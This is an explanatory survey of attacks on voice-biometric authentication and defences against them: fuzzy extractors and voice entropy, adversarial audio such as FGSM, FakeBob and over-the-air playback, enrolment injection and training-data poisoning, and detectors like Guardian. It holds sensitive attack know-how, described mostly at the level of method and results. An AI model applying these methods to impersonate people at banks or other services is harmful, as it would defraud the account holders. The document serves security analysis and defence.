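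Cryptographers have tried to give biometrics the same protection as passwords. A well-run service stores the output of a one-way function applied to the password, not the password itself. The function is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. At login, the service applies it again and checks that the two outputs are identical. This fails for a voice because two recordings of one person never give exactly the same embedding, and even a tiny difference in the input changes the output completely.

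Dodis and colleagues solved the matching problem with a fuzzy extractor, which consists of two procedures. At enrolment, the first takes a biometric reading *w* and produces a secret key *R* and helper data *P*, which can be public. At login, the second takes *P* and a new reading *w*′, and returns exactly the same key *R* if *w*′ is within a set distance *t* of *w*. The service can then store only *P* and a one-way function of *R*.

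A toy example shows how helper data can correct an error. Suppose a voice could be reduced to a whole number between 0 and 99, and a customer enrols with 37. The service keeps the last digit, 7, as helper data. At the next login the reading is 35, so the software picks the nearest number ending in 7 and recovers 37, which it then scrambles into a key. Any reading within 4 of the original gives the same result.

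Helper data gives a thief some information about the number, and it gives more when the system has to tolerate more variation. A thief who reads the 7 can narrow 100 possible numbers to 10. If voices varied more and the service had to tolerate errors of up to 9, it would need to keep the remainder after dividing by 20, which would leave the thief only 5 possibilities.

Enrolling in several places makes this worse. If a second organisation stored the remainder after dividing the same 37 by 9, a thief with both pieces of helper data could work out the number exactly. The basic guarantee by Dodis and colleagues doesn't cover repeated enrolment. Canetti, Fuller and colleagues (2016), in *Reusable Fuzzy Extractors for Low-Entropy Distributions*, study versions that stay secure when one person enrols the same biometric with several unrelated organisations.

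For a single enrolment, if the readings have at least *m* bits of min-entropy, *R* is almost indistinguishable from a random key, even to an attacker who has *P* and unlimited computing power. The proof requires no assumption about how the attacker works, but it does require the *m* bits of min-entropy. Whether voice readings have that much can't be proved mathematically, because it depends on how voices differ across the human population.

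Schemes for neural embeddings have also performed badly in practice. Prabhakar and colleagues attacked earlier fuzzy extractors for face embeddings, assuming that the thief had the whole database and could submit other faces to the system. In several settings, they used the helper data to reconstruct the protected faces with a success rate of over 60%. Their replacement scheme resisted all the attacks they tried. Its security proof also depends on an assumption about the entropy of the input, and they left audio to future work.

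### How unpredictable is a voice?

Tandogan and Sencar found that earlier estimates of the information in a voice ranged from 14 to 120 bits. They made their own estimates with i-vectors, the statistical summaries that preceded neural embeddings, by measuring how much recordings vary across the population and subtracting how much they vary within one speaker. For five-second samples, including recordings from 20,741 speakers at TEDx events, the result was 43 to 70 bits. For film dialogue, in which actors express a wider range of emotion, it was 13 to 31 bits. The film estimate comes from only 46 to 64 speakers, because few actors had enough usable lines.

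Even the highest of these estimates can't be used to complete the proof, because they are averages and the proof needs a worst case. Suppose half of all people had the same voice and the other half were spread evenly over 2<sup>40</sup> others. The average measure would give 21 bits, but the min-entropy, which measures the worst case, would be 1 bit, because an attacker who guessed the common voice would be right half the time. The estimates also depend on how finely the researchers rounded the data. With 100 samples per speaker, the TEDx figure rose from 44 to 86 bits as the rounding became finer, although the finer data did not identify speakers any better.

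Min-entropy itself is too optimistic for a system that tolerates errors, since the attacker only has to come close. Fuller, Reyzin and Smith (2016), in *When are Fuzzy Extractors Possible?*, therefore define fuzzy min-entropy:

$$H^{\text{fuzz}}_{t,\infty} = -\log_2 \max_{w'} \Pr[\,W \text{ lies within distance } t \text{ of } w'\,]$$

Here *W* is the enrolled reading of a random person, and *w*′ is the attacker's best single attempt. Fuller and colleagues show that no fuzzy extractor can be secure unless this number is high. In an abstract of the same paper, they add that a high value is enough if the designer knows the exact distribution of readings. Nobody knows that distribution for voices. Singh and Raj note that even the range of their 44 features across the human population has not been mapped.

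A master voice is an attempt to find the best *w*′ in this formula, so its success rate sets an upper bound on fuzzy min-entropy. The recordings in the experiment by Marras and colleagues matched 69% of women and 38% of men, which implies at most 0.5 bits for women and 1.4 bits for men, for that network and threshold.

An ordinary false acceptance rate also puts an upper limit on fuzzy min-entropy, because the attacker's best attempt must succeed at least as often as an average one. At a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, the limit is 10 bits, about the same as a random three-digit code. At 0.01%, it is 13.3 bits, the same as a random four-digit code. A voice may contain 70 bits of information by some measure, but a system with either of these false acceptance rates can't use most of it.

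Such low ceilings matter most after a data breach. Suppose a service uses a fuzzy extractor that tolerates as much variation as a threshold with a 0.1% false acceptance rate, and a thief steals its database. The thief can run recordings of the 5,994 speakers in the training part of VoxCeleb2 through the login procedure on their own computer, with no limit on attempts. On average, about six of these speakers would match each account. A six-digit code has the same weakness after a breach, because a computer can quickly try all one million possibilities. A password of 12 random letters and digits has 71 bits of min-entropy, far too much for this kind of search.

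## Laboratory experiments with altered audio

An attacker who can find out how a network responds to small changes in audio can take a recording of any speaker, often themselves, and calculate a change that makes the network accept it as the victim. A listener still hears the original speaker. This relies less on luck than running thousands of strangers' voices through a stolen database in the hope that one matches. In laboratory experiments since 2018, these altered recordings, called adversarial examples, have fooled speaker verification networks in up to 100% of attempts. The success rate usually falls when the attacker doesn't have the model or has to play the audio through a loudspeaker.

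### How a small change can move the score

Let *x* be the original recording, a list of measurements scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Let *t* be the victim's template and *θ* the threshold. The attacker looks for a change *δ* such that

$$s(x+\delta,\,t) \ge \theta \quad\text{and}\quad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every measurement } i$$

The first condition means the system accepts the attacker, and the second keeps the change quiet. A common limit in these experiments is *ε* = 0.002, which is 0.2% of the largest value a measurement can take.

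Such tiny changes can work because there are so many of them. Suppose the score were a simple weighted sum of the 48,000 measurements in a three-second recording, with every weight either 0.005 or −0.005. Moving each measurement by 0.002 in whichever direction raises the score would add 0.002 × 0.005 × 48,000 = 0.48, enough to raise a stranger's score from 0.2 to 0.68. Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.002, because the increases and decreases nearly cancel out. A network can therefore cope with street noise and still be fooled by a much quieter change calculated to raise the score.

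A real network is not a weighted sum, but for very small changes to a given recording it behaves much like one. The weights are then the gradient, which is the slope of the score with respect to each measurement. A white-box attacker can compute it exactly, using the same software that developers use for training. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step and moves every measurement by the full *ε* in the helpful direction:

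$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, s(x,t)\big)$$

The slopes change as the recording changes, so one large step can go wrong. Iterated attacks take several smaller steps, recompute the slopes after each one and trim any change that exceeds the limit. *AS2T* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) compared one-step and iterated attacks on an ECAPA-TDNN network with an equal error rate of about 1%. The experiment used recordings of ten people who had no account and kept every change within 0.002. One step got 57% of the recordings accepted as the target speaker, two steps got 99% and three got all of them.

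### The first attacks

Kreuk, Adi and colleagues (2018) knew of no earlier adversarial-example attack on speaker verification when they published *Fooling End-to-End Speaker Verification with Adversarial Examples*. They trained four versions of a fixed-phrase network, using two speech datasets and two types of acoustic features. The networks wrongly accepted between 1.5% and 11% of impostor recordings before the attack, and between 70% and 95% after a one-step white-box attack.

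The researchers also tested recordings altered using one network against a second network. When the second network was trained on a different speech dataset, the false acceptance rate rose from 12% to 46%. When it used different acoustic features, the rate rose from 16% to 46%.

Eight listeners judged each of 50 pairs of original and altered recordings. They heard both versions, then one of them again, and had to say which it was. They were right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. However, the attack altered the acoustic features rather than the sound itself, so the researchers had to rebuild audible speech from the features for both versions. The test therefore doesn't show whether either version sounded like untouched speech. The networks were also weak by today's standards, with an accuracy of 82% to 88% on ordinary test recordings.

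Later attackers sped up the process by training a second network to alter the audio. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Fool the Speaker Recognition*, built one that alters speech more than 20 times faster than real time on an ordinary processor. They used it against SincNet, a network that identified which of 462 people was speaking, and SincNet misidentified 99.2% of the altered sentences. Making it name a particular person was harder, with a success rate that averaged 72% over five chosen targets and ranged from 58% to 91%.

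Researchers usually report the loudness of such changes as a signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the power of the speech with the power of what the attacker added. Each 10-decibel increase means the ratio is ten times larger, so a higher figure means a quieter change. The SincNet paper reports 57 decibels, but its printed formula squares the power ratio, which doubles the decibel figure. By the usual definition, the figure would be about 29 decibels, similar to those for other attacks.

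A universal perturbation is a single change that an attacker can add to many different recordings. The attacker looks for one that raises the average score across a set of recordings. This takes longer than finding a change for one recording, but it leaves nothing to calculate during the attack. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2020 attack of this type by Xie and colleagues that also accounts for echoes in the room.

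A universal perturbation, which works on many recordings, doesn't necessarily work on many networks. In *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021) made universal perturbations for SincNet and tried them on five networks with different designs. Even when the limit on the change was 0.3, 150 times the common 0.002, the networks identified the speaker correctly in at least 99.9% of recordings.

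### Learning from a system's answers

An attacker without a copy of the model can't compute the gradient but may be able to estimate it. *Who is Real Bob?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack called FakeBob that does this by submitting many copies of a recording, each with different random noise, and comparing their scores. The noise in the higher-scoring copies indicates roughly which way to move each measurement. FakeBob moves the measurements slightly in that direction, then repeats the process.

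FakeBob also has to estimate the threshold, since a service may return a score without disclosing the score required for acceptance. It raises the recording's score in stages until the system first accepts the recording, then uses that score as its estimate. In tests on i-vector systems, the estimates were about 0.02 to 0.03 above the true thresholds, which were between 1.45 and 1.84 on those systems' scale.

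Against i-vector verification systems, 99% of attempts succeeded, and the speech was about 1,400 times as powerful as the alteration (31.6 decibels). Each attempt took an average of 4,200 submissions and 34 minutes. Attempts needed about 1,550 submissions when the original speaker and the target were of the same gender, and 6,750 when they were not. The researchers report similar results for an x-vector network. However, they had set a lenient threshold on the i-vector systems, which let in 11% of unaltered impostor recordings.

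Talentedsoft, a commercial Chinese system, was no harder to fool. It had false acceptance and false rejection rates of 0.15% in the researchers' test, but all 100 attempts against it succeeded, taking 2,500 submissions on average.

*Adversarial attacks and defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems* (2022), a survey, argues that FakeBob's real-world use is limited because it needs minutes to make each recording. The delay matters little when the attacker can prepare a recording in advance, but it is a serious obstacle when the service asks for a random sentence and expects an answer within seconds. Chen and colleagues suggest such prompts as a defence against this kind of attack, because the attacker would also have to pass the software's check of the words.

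### Attacks that transfer between models

Some services return no score at all, which leaves the attacker to try recordings prepared on another model. Wang and colleagues measured how often this succeeds between four networks, all trained on VoxCeleb2 and all with equal error rates of 1% to 2% on VoxCeleb1. They allowed changes of up to 0.01. With full knowledge of a network, the attack succeeded every time. The table shows what happened when the attacker had only the other three:

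| Network under attack | Best result using one other network | Using all three others together | The same, after loudspeaker and microphone |
|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet3 | 72.0% | 88.9% | 79.5% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 56.7% | 70.3% | 57.8% |
| ResNet | 49.1% | 66.7% | 60.3% |
| x-vector | 78.2% | 88.2% | 75.8% |

Combining networks helps because a change that fools three of them is less likely to depend on a quirk of one.

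The results of the AS2T experiments are much less alarming. The experiments covered 14 models and aimed to make a model pick a particular person out of ten. Recordings altered using one model raised the success rate on another by at most 18 percentage points, and usually by less than 5. For HuBERT, the only large self-supervised model tested, the rise never exceeded half a point.

Several differences could explain the gap. Wang and colleagues allowed changes five times as large. Their attacks only had to pass a threshold, while those in the AS2T test had to outscore nine other enrolled speakers. Their four networks were also trained on the same recordings, whereas the 14 models in the AS2T test were trained on recordings from several collections. A service that trains on its own customers' calls may therefore be harder to attack this way than one that uses a network trained only on VoxCeleb,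 but neither study tested a model trained on private data.

Transfer can also work much better in one direction than the other. Recordings altered using SincNet reduced the accuracy of a network called GE2E by 37 percentage points, while those altered using GE2E reduced SincNet's by only 4. A network's design is therefore a poor guide to which other networks attackers could use against it.

The FakeBob paper tested whether recordings altered to fool other systems would also fool Microsoft Azure, which returned only a decision and a rough confidence level. On Azure's identification service, 26% of the altered recordings passed as the target speaker. On its fixed-phrase verification service, Azure refused to process 190 of 200 recordings because they were too noisy, and accepted one of the remaining ten. The paper counts this as a success rate of 10%, but for an attacker who has to submit all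 200 it is 0.5%. The changes were loud because they were 25 times as large as in the paper's digital tests, to help them work on an unfamiliar system. A simple noise check stopped most of the recordings sent to the verification service, although it might also turn away genuine callers in noisy places.

### Rooms, loudspeakers and telephone lines

An attacker who plays audio to a microphone loses control over the individual measurements. The loudspeaker and the microphone strengthen some frequencies and weaken others. Sound also reaches the microphone by many routes, so each measurement arrives mixed with delayed echoes of earlier ones, and background noise adds to all of them. Researchers model the result as

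$$y = r \otimes (x+\delta) + n$$

Here *n* is the background noise and *r* is the room's impulse response, which is what a microphone would record after a single sharp click. The symbol ⊗ means that each measurement produces its own weakened and delayed copy of that response. To make a change that survives these effects, the attacker looks for one that works on average across many rooms and noises, rather than one that works perfectly on the clean file.

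In the AS2T experiments, Chen and colleagues simulated the effects of echoes and noise on altered recordings. To allow for echoes, they prepared recordings using 1,000 simulated rooms, then tested them with 325 impulse responses measured in real rooms. An attack that ignored echoes succeeded in 80% of cases, and one that allowed for them succeeded in 99.9%. Allowing for noise made a larger difference, raising the success rate from 1.3% to 89.6% when white noise was as powerful as the speech. However, the attacker only needed the system to mistake an enrolled person for anyone else, which is easier than impersonating a chosen victim. The changes to the audio were also four times as large as the commonly used limit.

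FakeBob went through real loudspeakers. The researchers played its recordings in a quiet room to an i-vector system that identified enrolled speakers and rejected strangers:

| Distance from loudspeaker to phone | Altered recordings accepted as the victim | Genuine recordings refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 100% | 0% |
| 2 metres | 70% | 5% |
| 4 metres | 40% | 10% |
| 8 metres | 10% | 32% |

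A phone's owner normally speaks from well under a metre away, and an attacker holding the phone could do the same. Distance therefore protects a smart speaker across the room better than it protects a stolen phone.

The changes had to be much louder to work over the air than in the digital attack. In the verification test, 76% of altered recordings fooled the i-vector system at one metre, but the speech was only about 9.5 times as powerful as the change, compared with about 1,400 times in the digital attack. In a survey with 108 valid responses, participants heard noise in 85% of the recordings that worked over the air, 20% of those with quieter changes that didn't work and 11% of ordinary recordings. A human agent on the line might become suspicious or might assume that the connection was bad.

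The 70% success rate reported for Azure over the air covers only recordings that had already fooled Azure as files, which were 26% of those the researchers made. If the rest would have failed over the air, the success rate for all the recordings would be about 18%.

Wang and colleagues used three loudspeakers and three phones in a soundproof studio, with the phone 30 centimetres from the loudspeaker. White-box attacks on ECAPA-TDNN still succeeded every time, but the success rate against RawNet3 fell from 100% to 33.5%. RawNet3 works directly on the sound wave, while the other three networks start from features modelled on human hearing, which are less sensitive to small distortions. AS2T had concluded that distortion from equipment matters little compared with echoes and noise, but the RawNet3 result suggests that this depends on the network.

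Wang and colleagues then trained another network to predict how a recording would sound after passing through a particular loudspeaker and phone, and added this network to the attack. The success rate against RawNet3 doubled to 66.9%. The rate against ECAPA-TDNN rose from 57.8% to 75.8%, using only the other three verification networks to develop the attack.

Telephone lines also distort audio. Software called a codec compresses speech, keeping mainly what listeners need to understand it, and mobile connections may lose short stretches. A traditional line carries only frequencies up to about 3,400 hertz, so it would remove the sound that some attacks rely on. The changes that Li, Zhang and colleagues made to fool SincNet, for example, were strongest between 7,000 and 8,000 hertz. An attacker could restrict the changes to lower frequencies and include a model of the codec in the calculation,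 as researchers do with rooms. None of the experiments described here sent altered audio through a phone call, so they don't show how well this would work.

### Training a network to resist

The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network during training and teaches it the right answer for the altered recordings. Joshi and colleagues tested this on an x-vector network that identified speakers. The attacker had access to the retrained network and tried to make it name anyone except the true speaker.

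An iterated attack limited to changes of 0.001 reduced the undefended network's accuracy from 100% to 2%. After training on changes of that size, the network was 90% accurate under the same attack and 97% accurate on ordinary speech. But when the attacker used changes ten times as large, accuracy fell to 20%. Training on the larger changes raised this only to 39% and reduced accuracy on ordinary speech to 71%. A bank that used the stronger training would reject many honest customers and still stop less than half of the attacks.

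### Cleaning the audio first

Other defences try to remove the attacker's change from the audio before it reaches the network, without changing the network itself. One option is to add random noise, which masks the attacker's carefully designed pattern. Averaging over many noisy copies can also support a mathematical proof of robustness, but Joshi and colleagues used a single copy per decision and measured only how well the defence worked in experiments.

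The experiments also used a vocoder, a program that rebuilds speech from a picture of its frequencies over time. A vocoder trained on ordinary speech tends to leave out details not found in ordinary speech, which can include the attacker's change to the audio.

The test of any such defence is an adaptive attack, which means one designed by someone who knows the defence is there. Joshi and colleagues tried two kinds of attacker against the vocoder. One could run audio through it but had to guess at its slopes, using a simpler function in its place. The other had the vocoder itself and could calculate the slopes exactly. The table shows the accuracy of speaker identification when the attacker could change each measurement by up to 0.01:

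| Defence | Accuracy on ordinary speech | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Random noise | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| Vocoder, slopes approximated | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Vocoder, slopes exact | 97.0% | 0.8% |
| Noise and vocoder, slopes approximated | 95.6% | 96.9% |
| Noise and vocoder, slopes exact | 95.8% | 86.7% |

The vocoder looked almost perfect against an attacker who had no copy of it, but it was nearly useless against one who did. Its protection depended on secrecy, which is hard to rely on when the design is public and anyone can train a similar vocoder. Testing only the first attacker would have made the problem look close to solved.

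Random noise held up much better in identification, but the results were far worse when the researchers moved to verification. They gave the attacker the exact vocoder and measured equal error rates, for which 50% is no better than tossing a coin:

| Largest change allowed | No defence | Vocoder | Noise and vocoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary speech) | 2.2% | 3.1% | 21.3% |
| 0.0001 | 48.9% | 24.0% | 22.3% |
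| 0.001 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 27.9% |
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 49.5% |

The vocoder alone helped only against the smallest changes. Adding noise extended the protection to changes of 0.001, but changes of 0.01 still defeated it. These attacks made genuine users fail as well as impostors pass, and the error rates include both. The noise also raised the error rate on ordinary speech almost tenfold, to a fifth, which is too high for a bank to use. The researchers had retrained the identification network to work with noisy speech, and similar retraining might reduce the errors that noise causes in verification.

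Simpler filters did no better against FakeBob. Its designers tried smoothing the sound wave, rounding its values, taking fewer measurements per second, and checking for consistency over time, which had worked in speech recognition. None of the four gave much protection when the designers attacked the systems with the defences switched on. Smoothing made the attack require more computation but didn't stop it.

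### Detecting altered audio

A service could also try to detect altered audio and reject it. Many detectors rebuild the recording, for instance with a vocoder, and compare the verification scores before and after. Rebuilding should barely change the score of ordinary speech, but it may destroy the alteration that makes a recording adversarial. The mask diffusion detector of Bai and colleagues rebuilds the recording by hiding parts of its spectrogram, adding noise and having a model restore the speech using a transcript.

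Comparing scores works less well when the attacker prepared the recording on a different network, because the score then changes less. Wang and colleagues tested a vocoder-based detector on a large collection of attacks. It missed 30% of them and wrongly flagged 12% of genuine recordings.

Their own detector, CODA-OCC, learns only from genuine speech and doesn't use verification scores. It finds features that place genuine recordings close together and flags whatever falls too far from them. The developer therefore doesn't have to anticipate every attack, but the detector can also flag genuine speech that differs from its training recordings. A basic version trained on audiobooks flagged 66% of genuine VoxCeleb2 clips as attacks because they sounded different from audiobooks. CODA-OCC also learns from genuine VoxCeleb2 clips, which reduces this problem, and reached an equal error rate of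 11.2%. It still wrongly flagged 20% of VoxCeleb2 clips, compared with 3% of audiobook recordings.

An error rate of 11% is high for a service where attacks are rare. If a bank receives a million calls and 100 of them are attacks, a detector with this error rate would catch about 89 of the attacks but also flag about 110,000 genuine callers. The bank could send flagged callers to a second check instead of refusing them, but then more than a tenth of genuine callers would be unable to log in by voice alone.

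The test data may also make the detector look better than it is. About 93% of the altered recordings had been played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded with a microphone, while the genuine ones were the original files. CODA-OCC may therefore be reacting partly to traces of playback. Detecting those traces would still be useful against someone playing audio to a phone, but not against someone who submits a file. A fairer test would include genuine speech played through the same equipment.

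Wang and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the detector. Such an attacker could search for a change to the audio that gets past both the verification network and the detector. This is harder than getting past the network alone, but the principle is the same. Chen and colleagues cite work on images in which detectors trained on adversarial examples added no protection once the attacker took them into account. The failure of the vocoder defence is a reason for similar caution about detectors that rebuild speech. Attacks on detectors of cloned speech show the same problem.

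### What the attackers had to work with

In several of these experiments, the attacker had access to more than the model. Wang and colleagues calculated each change using the victim's enrolment recording, which the system later used for comparison. A real attacker would usually have a different recording, made on another day and perhaps with another microphone. Changes calculated from that recording would be based on a slightly different template from the enrolled one, so more attempts might fail.

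An attacker with a good recording of the victim could also replay it or clone the voice, which takes less expertise. According to Chen and colleagues, one advantage of altered audio is that it doesn't sound like the victim, so a person who knows the victim's voice wouldn't notice the impersonation. This could matter in a shared home or office, but it matters less on an automated phone line, where nobody is listening.

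FakeBob's direct attack needs no recording of the victim, but the system must return a score for each of thousands of attempts. If a bank allowed three failed attempts a day on each account, the 2,500 submissions used against Talentedsoft would take more than two years. Hiding the scores would block this form of the attack. Chen and colleagues suggest adapting a method from image recognition that needs only the system's decision, but they did not test it.

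The experiments also used more lenient thresholds than a bank might choose. Many used the equal error rate threshold, at which a good network accepts about one ordinary impostor in a hundred. An attacker would have to alter the audio more to pass a stricter threshold. This would probably not stop a white-box attacker, since three small steps were enough to fool ECAPA-TDNN every time. It could be more effective against transferred recordings, which often fail even at the lenient setting.

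The FakeBob study sent audio files to two commercial systems through an interface meant for companies that build voice checks into their own products. Even the recordings played over the air were first captured with a phone and then sent to Azure this way. A bank's customers, and anyone impersonating them, would normally have to go through its app or phone line, where the bank can limit attempts, withhold the score and add a spoofing detector.

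## Laboratory experiments with tampered enrolment and training data

An attacker with access to a customer's enrolment can use enrolment injection to create a voice template that matches both the customer's voice and the attacker's, then log in by speaking normally. A spoofing detector at login doesn't help, because the speech is live and human. The customer can usually still log in, and so has little reason to suspect anything.

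The fullest test of this attack is in a 2022 paper by Li, Baird and Lin, revised in 2023. They first enrolled with Amazon's Alexa, which required four phrases, and Apple's Siri, which required three.

### Replacing half of the victim's recordings

The study combined enrolment injection with data poisoning. The attacker poisons the training data by breaking into the developer's database and filing their own recordings under other people's names, so that the network learns to place the attacker's voice close to many others. The attacker injects recordings at enrolment by intercepting the connection between a new user and the service (a man-in-the-middle attack) and replacing half of the user's files. Neither step requires knowledge of the network's weights.

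The researchers tested two networks that turn a recording into 512 numbers: Deep Speaker and a model from Oxford University's Visual Geometry Group (VGG). They used VoxCeleb and LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. With LibriSpeech, they trained each network on 1,172 speakers and tested it on up to 1,166 others. Each test user had ten recordings, and the researchers replaced five of each victim's with the attacker's. An attack succeeded if the attacker could then log in to the victim's account.

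The table shows the success rates for networks trained on clean data and for networks whose training data had the attacker's voice filed under 5% or 10% of the speakers. Every figure includes enrolment injection:

| Network and recordings | Clean training data | 5% of speakers poisoned | 10% of speakers poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Speaker, LibriSpeech | 88.0% | 89.5% | 93.2% |
| Deep Speaker, VoxCeleb | 93.7% | 95.3% | Not reported |
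| VGG, LibriSpeech | 88.5% | 88.0% | 79.5% |
| VGG, VoxCeleb | 99.7% | 99.5% | Not reported |

The success rate of "as high as 99.7%" that the paper highlights comes from a network trained without poisoned data. Most of the attack's success came from enrolment injection, which succeeded at least 88% of the time on all four clean networks. Poisoning raised the success rate by up to five percentage points for Deep Speaker and lowered it by nine for VGG on LibriSpeech. Li, Baird and Lin conclude that poisoning makes impersonation easier, but only the Deep Speaker results support this.

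Even those differences may be partly due to chance. The paper doesn't state how many attacks each percentage represents. If the researchers attacked 10% of the LibriSpeech test users, or about 117 people, the rise from 88.0% to 93.2% would be six more successful attacks. They also didn't test poisoning without enrolment injection, so the table can't show the effect of poisoning alone. They don't report the threshold either, and a lenient one would have made every attack easier.

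Poisoning reduced the networks' overall accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points, so a developer who checked only accuracy would probably have missed it.

### Why one template can match two people

Enrolment injection works because the template is an average of embeddings. Suppose that all the victim's recordings produce the same embedding *v*, that all the attacker's produce *a*, and that both have length 1. If the attacker replaces a share *λ* of the recordings, the template is

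$$t = (1-\lambda)\,v + \lambda\,a$$

Two unrelated voices have embeddings roughly at right angles, so their similarity is close to 0. The attacker's and victim's similarities to the template are then

$$\cos(a,t) = \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\lambda^2+(1-\lambda)^2}} \qquad \cos(v,t) = \frac{1-\lambda}{\sqrt{\lambda^2+(1-\lambda)^2}}$$

When the attacker replaces half of the recordings, the attacker and the victim both score 0.71. When the attacker replaces one of four recordings, the attacker scores 0.32 and the victim 0.95.

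Similar voices blend even better. *Worst-Case Morphs* (2021), a paper on face recognition, shows that the midpoint between two embeddings at an angle *θ* has a similarity of cos(*θ*/2) with each. This similarity is 0.71 when the embeddings are at right angles and 0.87 when they are 60 degrees apart.

Real embeddings are less tidy, because one person's recordings differ from each other. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025) reports similarities for 100 random pairs of LibriSpeech recordings by the same speaker and 100 pairs by different speakers. The averages were 0.66 and 0.09. The table applies these averages to every pair of recordings and compares the results with the simple calculation:

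| Recordings replaced | Attacker, simple | Victim, simple | Attacker, measured averages | Victim, measured averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| 1 of 4 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

With a threshold of 0.5, an attacker who replaced half of the recordings would typically get in, but one who replaced a quarter would not. A threshold of 0.6 would typically keep out both attackers, but it would also refuse the victim whenever half of the recordings had been replaced. The victim might then complain, which would expose the attack, or enrol again, which would undo it. These are averages, so an attacker whose voice resembles the victim's could succeed with fewer recordings.

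The calculation also assumes that the service averages its recordings, which some services may not do. If a service stored each recording separately and accepted a match with any of them, one injected recording would be enough. If it required a match with most of them, the attacker would have to replace more than half. *Probabilistic Back-ends for Online Speaker Recognition and Clustering* (2023) found that a statistical method of combining several recordings was more accurate than averaging their embeddings, but did not test tampered enrolments.

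### Training a network to accept one voice everywhere

Geometry also helps to explain why poisoning added so little. No embedding can be close to many unrelated ones. An embedding equally similar to two unrelated voices can score at most 0.71 with each, and this limit falls to 0.5 with four voices and 0.1 with 100. Li, Baird and Lin had expected poisoning to make the attacker's voice "like a master key", close to many other voices at once.

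Training can overcome this limit only by moving everyone's embeddings closer together. For the attacker to score 0.5 with every member of a large population, two strangers must score at least about 0.25 with each other on average. This leaves less room in the embedding space to separate speakers.

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *A Universal Identity Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification based on Siamese Network*, tried to create such a voice. The attacker adds no special sound to the recordings and knows nothing about the people who will later enrol. The researchers compared two ways of training the network. One replaced some speakers' recordings with the attacker's and otherwise trained as usual. The other also changed the training objective, so that it explicitly pulled the attacker's embeddings towards the average of each speaker's:

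| Training method | Success on TIMIT | Success on VoxCeleb1 |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced recordings | 10–36% | 16–22% |
| Changed objective | 88–92% | 75–87% |

The ranges cover three ways of choosing the attacker's recordings. TIMIT is a small collection of read American English.

As the geometry suggests, the changed objective made the networks slightly worse at telling people apart. The equal error rate rose from 4.3% to between 4.5% and 4.8% on TIMIT, and from 12.0% to between 13.9% and 14.4% on VoxCeleb1. Even the unmodified network was far less accurate on VoxCeleb1 than current networks, so the results may not apply to a modern service. The test also favoured the attacker, because an attack counted as successful if the system accepted any one of several recordings.

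The stronger method requires control of the training procedure as well as the data. A dishonest supplier would have that control, but someone who added files to a public collection would not.

### How the Guardian detector works

Li, Baird and Lin designed a neural network called Guardian to detect accounts whose enrolment recordings come from two people. Guardian examines embeddings, so it can run after the speaker verification network, which needs no changes.

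When a user enrols with ten recordings, the software groups the recordings' embeddings into ten random pairs. It arranges each pair in a 32-by-32 grid, alternating 32 numbers from one embedding with the corresponding 32 from the other. A small neural network scans the grid, comparing the two embeddings position by position, and estimates the probability that someone has tampered with the account. The ten probabilities form a profile of the account. The software finds the 11 most similar profiles in its training data and classifies the account as normal or attacked, according to the majority of those profiles.

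Guardian caught 46% of attacked accounts using one random pair of recordings and 95% using ten. More pairs help because a random pair contains one recording from each of the two people only 56% of the time. Otherwise, both recordings come from the same person, and comparing them does not reveal an attack.

The balance of attacked and normal accounts in the detector's training data mattered even more. When attacked accounts made up about one in 20 examples, the detector learned to classify almost everything as normal and caught only 27% of attacks. The researchers therefore trained several Deep Speaker networks with different victims and pooled the attacked accounts, which raised the ratio of attacked to normal accounts to 1:5.

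| Test | Attacked accounts caught | Normal accounts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Speaker, LibriSpeech, 5% poisoned | 95.2% | 5.7% |
| The same, 10% poisoned | 91.0% | 5.8% |
| Deep Speaker, LibriSpeech, clean training data | 98.1% | 3.1% |
| Deep Speaker, VoxCeleb, poisoned | 83.1% | 13.5% |
| Cloned recordings of the victim, LibriSpeech | 13.6% | 0.5% |

VoxCeleb's noisier recordings more than doubled the false alarms, which is a concern for a service whose customers enrol by phone. Guardian also missed most of the cloned recordings in a test where five of the victim's recordings were synthetic imitations of the victim's own voice. Guardian checks for a second speaker, and the imitations didn't add one.

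The researchers suggest adding a separate detector for synthetic speech. The one they tested, DeepSonar, caught 94% of the accounts with cloned recordings but only 5% of those with an attacker's real speech, so a service would need both the detector and the defence it supplements. If their errors were independent, the two together would wrongly flag about 11% of normal enrolments.

### About 600 false alarms for each attack caught

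As with the detectors of altered audio, rare attacks would mean mostly false alarms. Suppose that a service enrols a million customers and attackers tamper with one enrolment in 10,000:

| | Enrolments | Flagged by Guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 100 | 95 |
| Normal | 999,900 | 56,994 |

The service would have about 600 false alarms for each attack it caught. Li, Baird and Lin propose suspending a flagged enrolment while human experts investigate. Investigating the false alarms in this example for five minutes each would take about 4,700 hours.

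The detector looks more practical in the experiments because attackers had tampered with about 5% of the accounts. At that rate, nearly half of its alarms would be correct.

A service could reduce the work by asking flagged customers to enrol again through a different channel, such as a branch or a phone call. An attacker who controlled only the first channel couldn't tamper with the second enrolment. Most flagged customers would be genuine, though, and would have to repeat the recordings for no apparent reason.

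### Is a simple comparison enough?

A speaker verification network is already built to tell whether two recordings come from the same person, so a service could use it to compare each enrolment recording with the others and flag any that don't match. Li, Baird and Lin argue that simple methods like this would fail, but they didn't test this one fairly.

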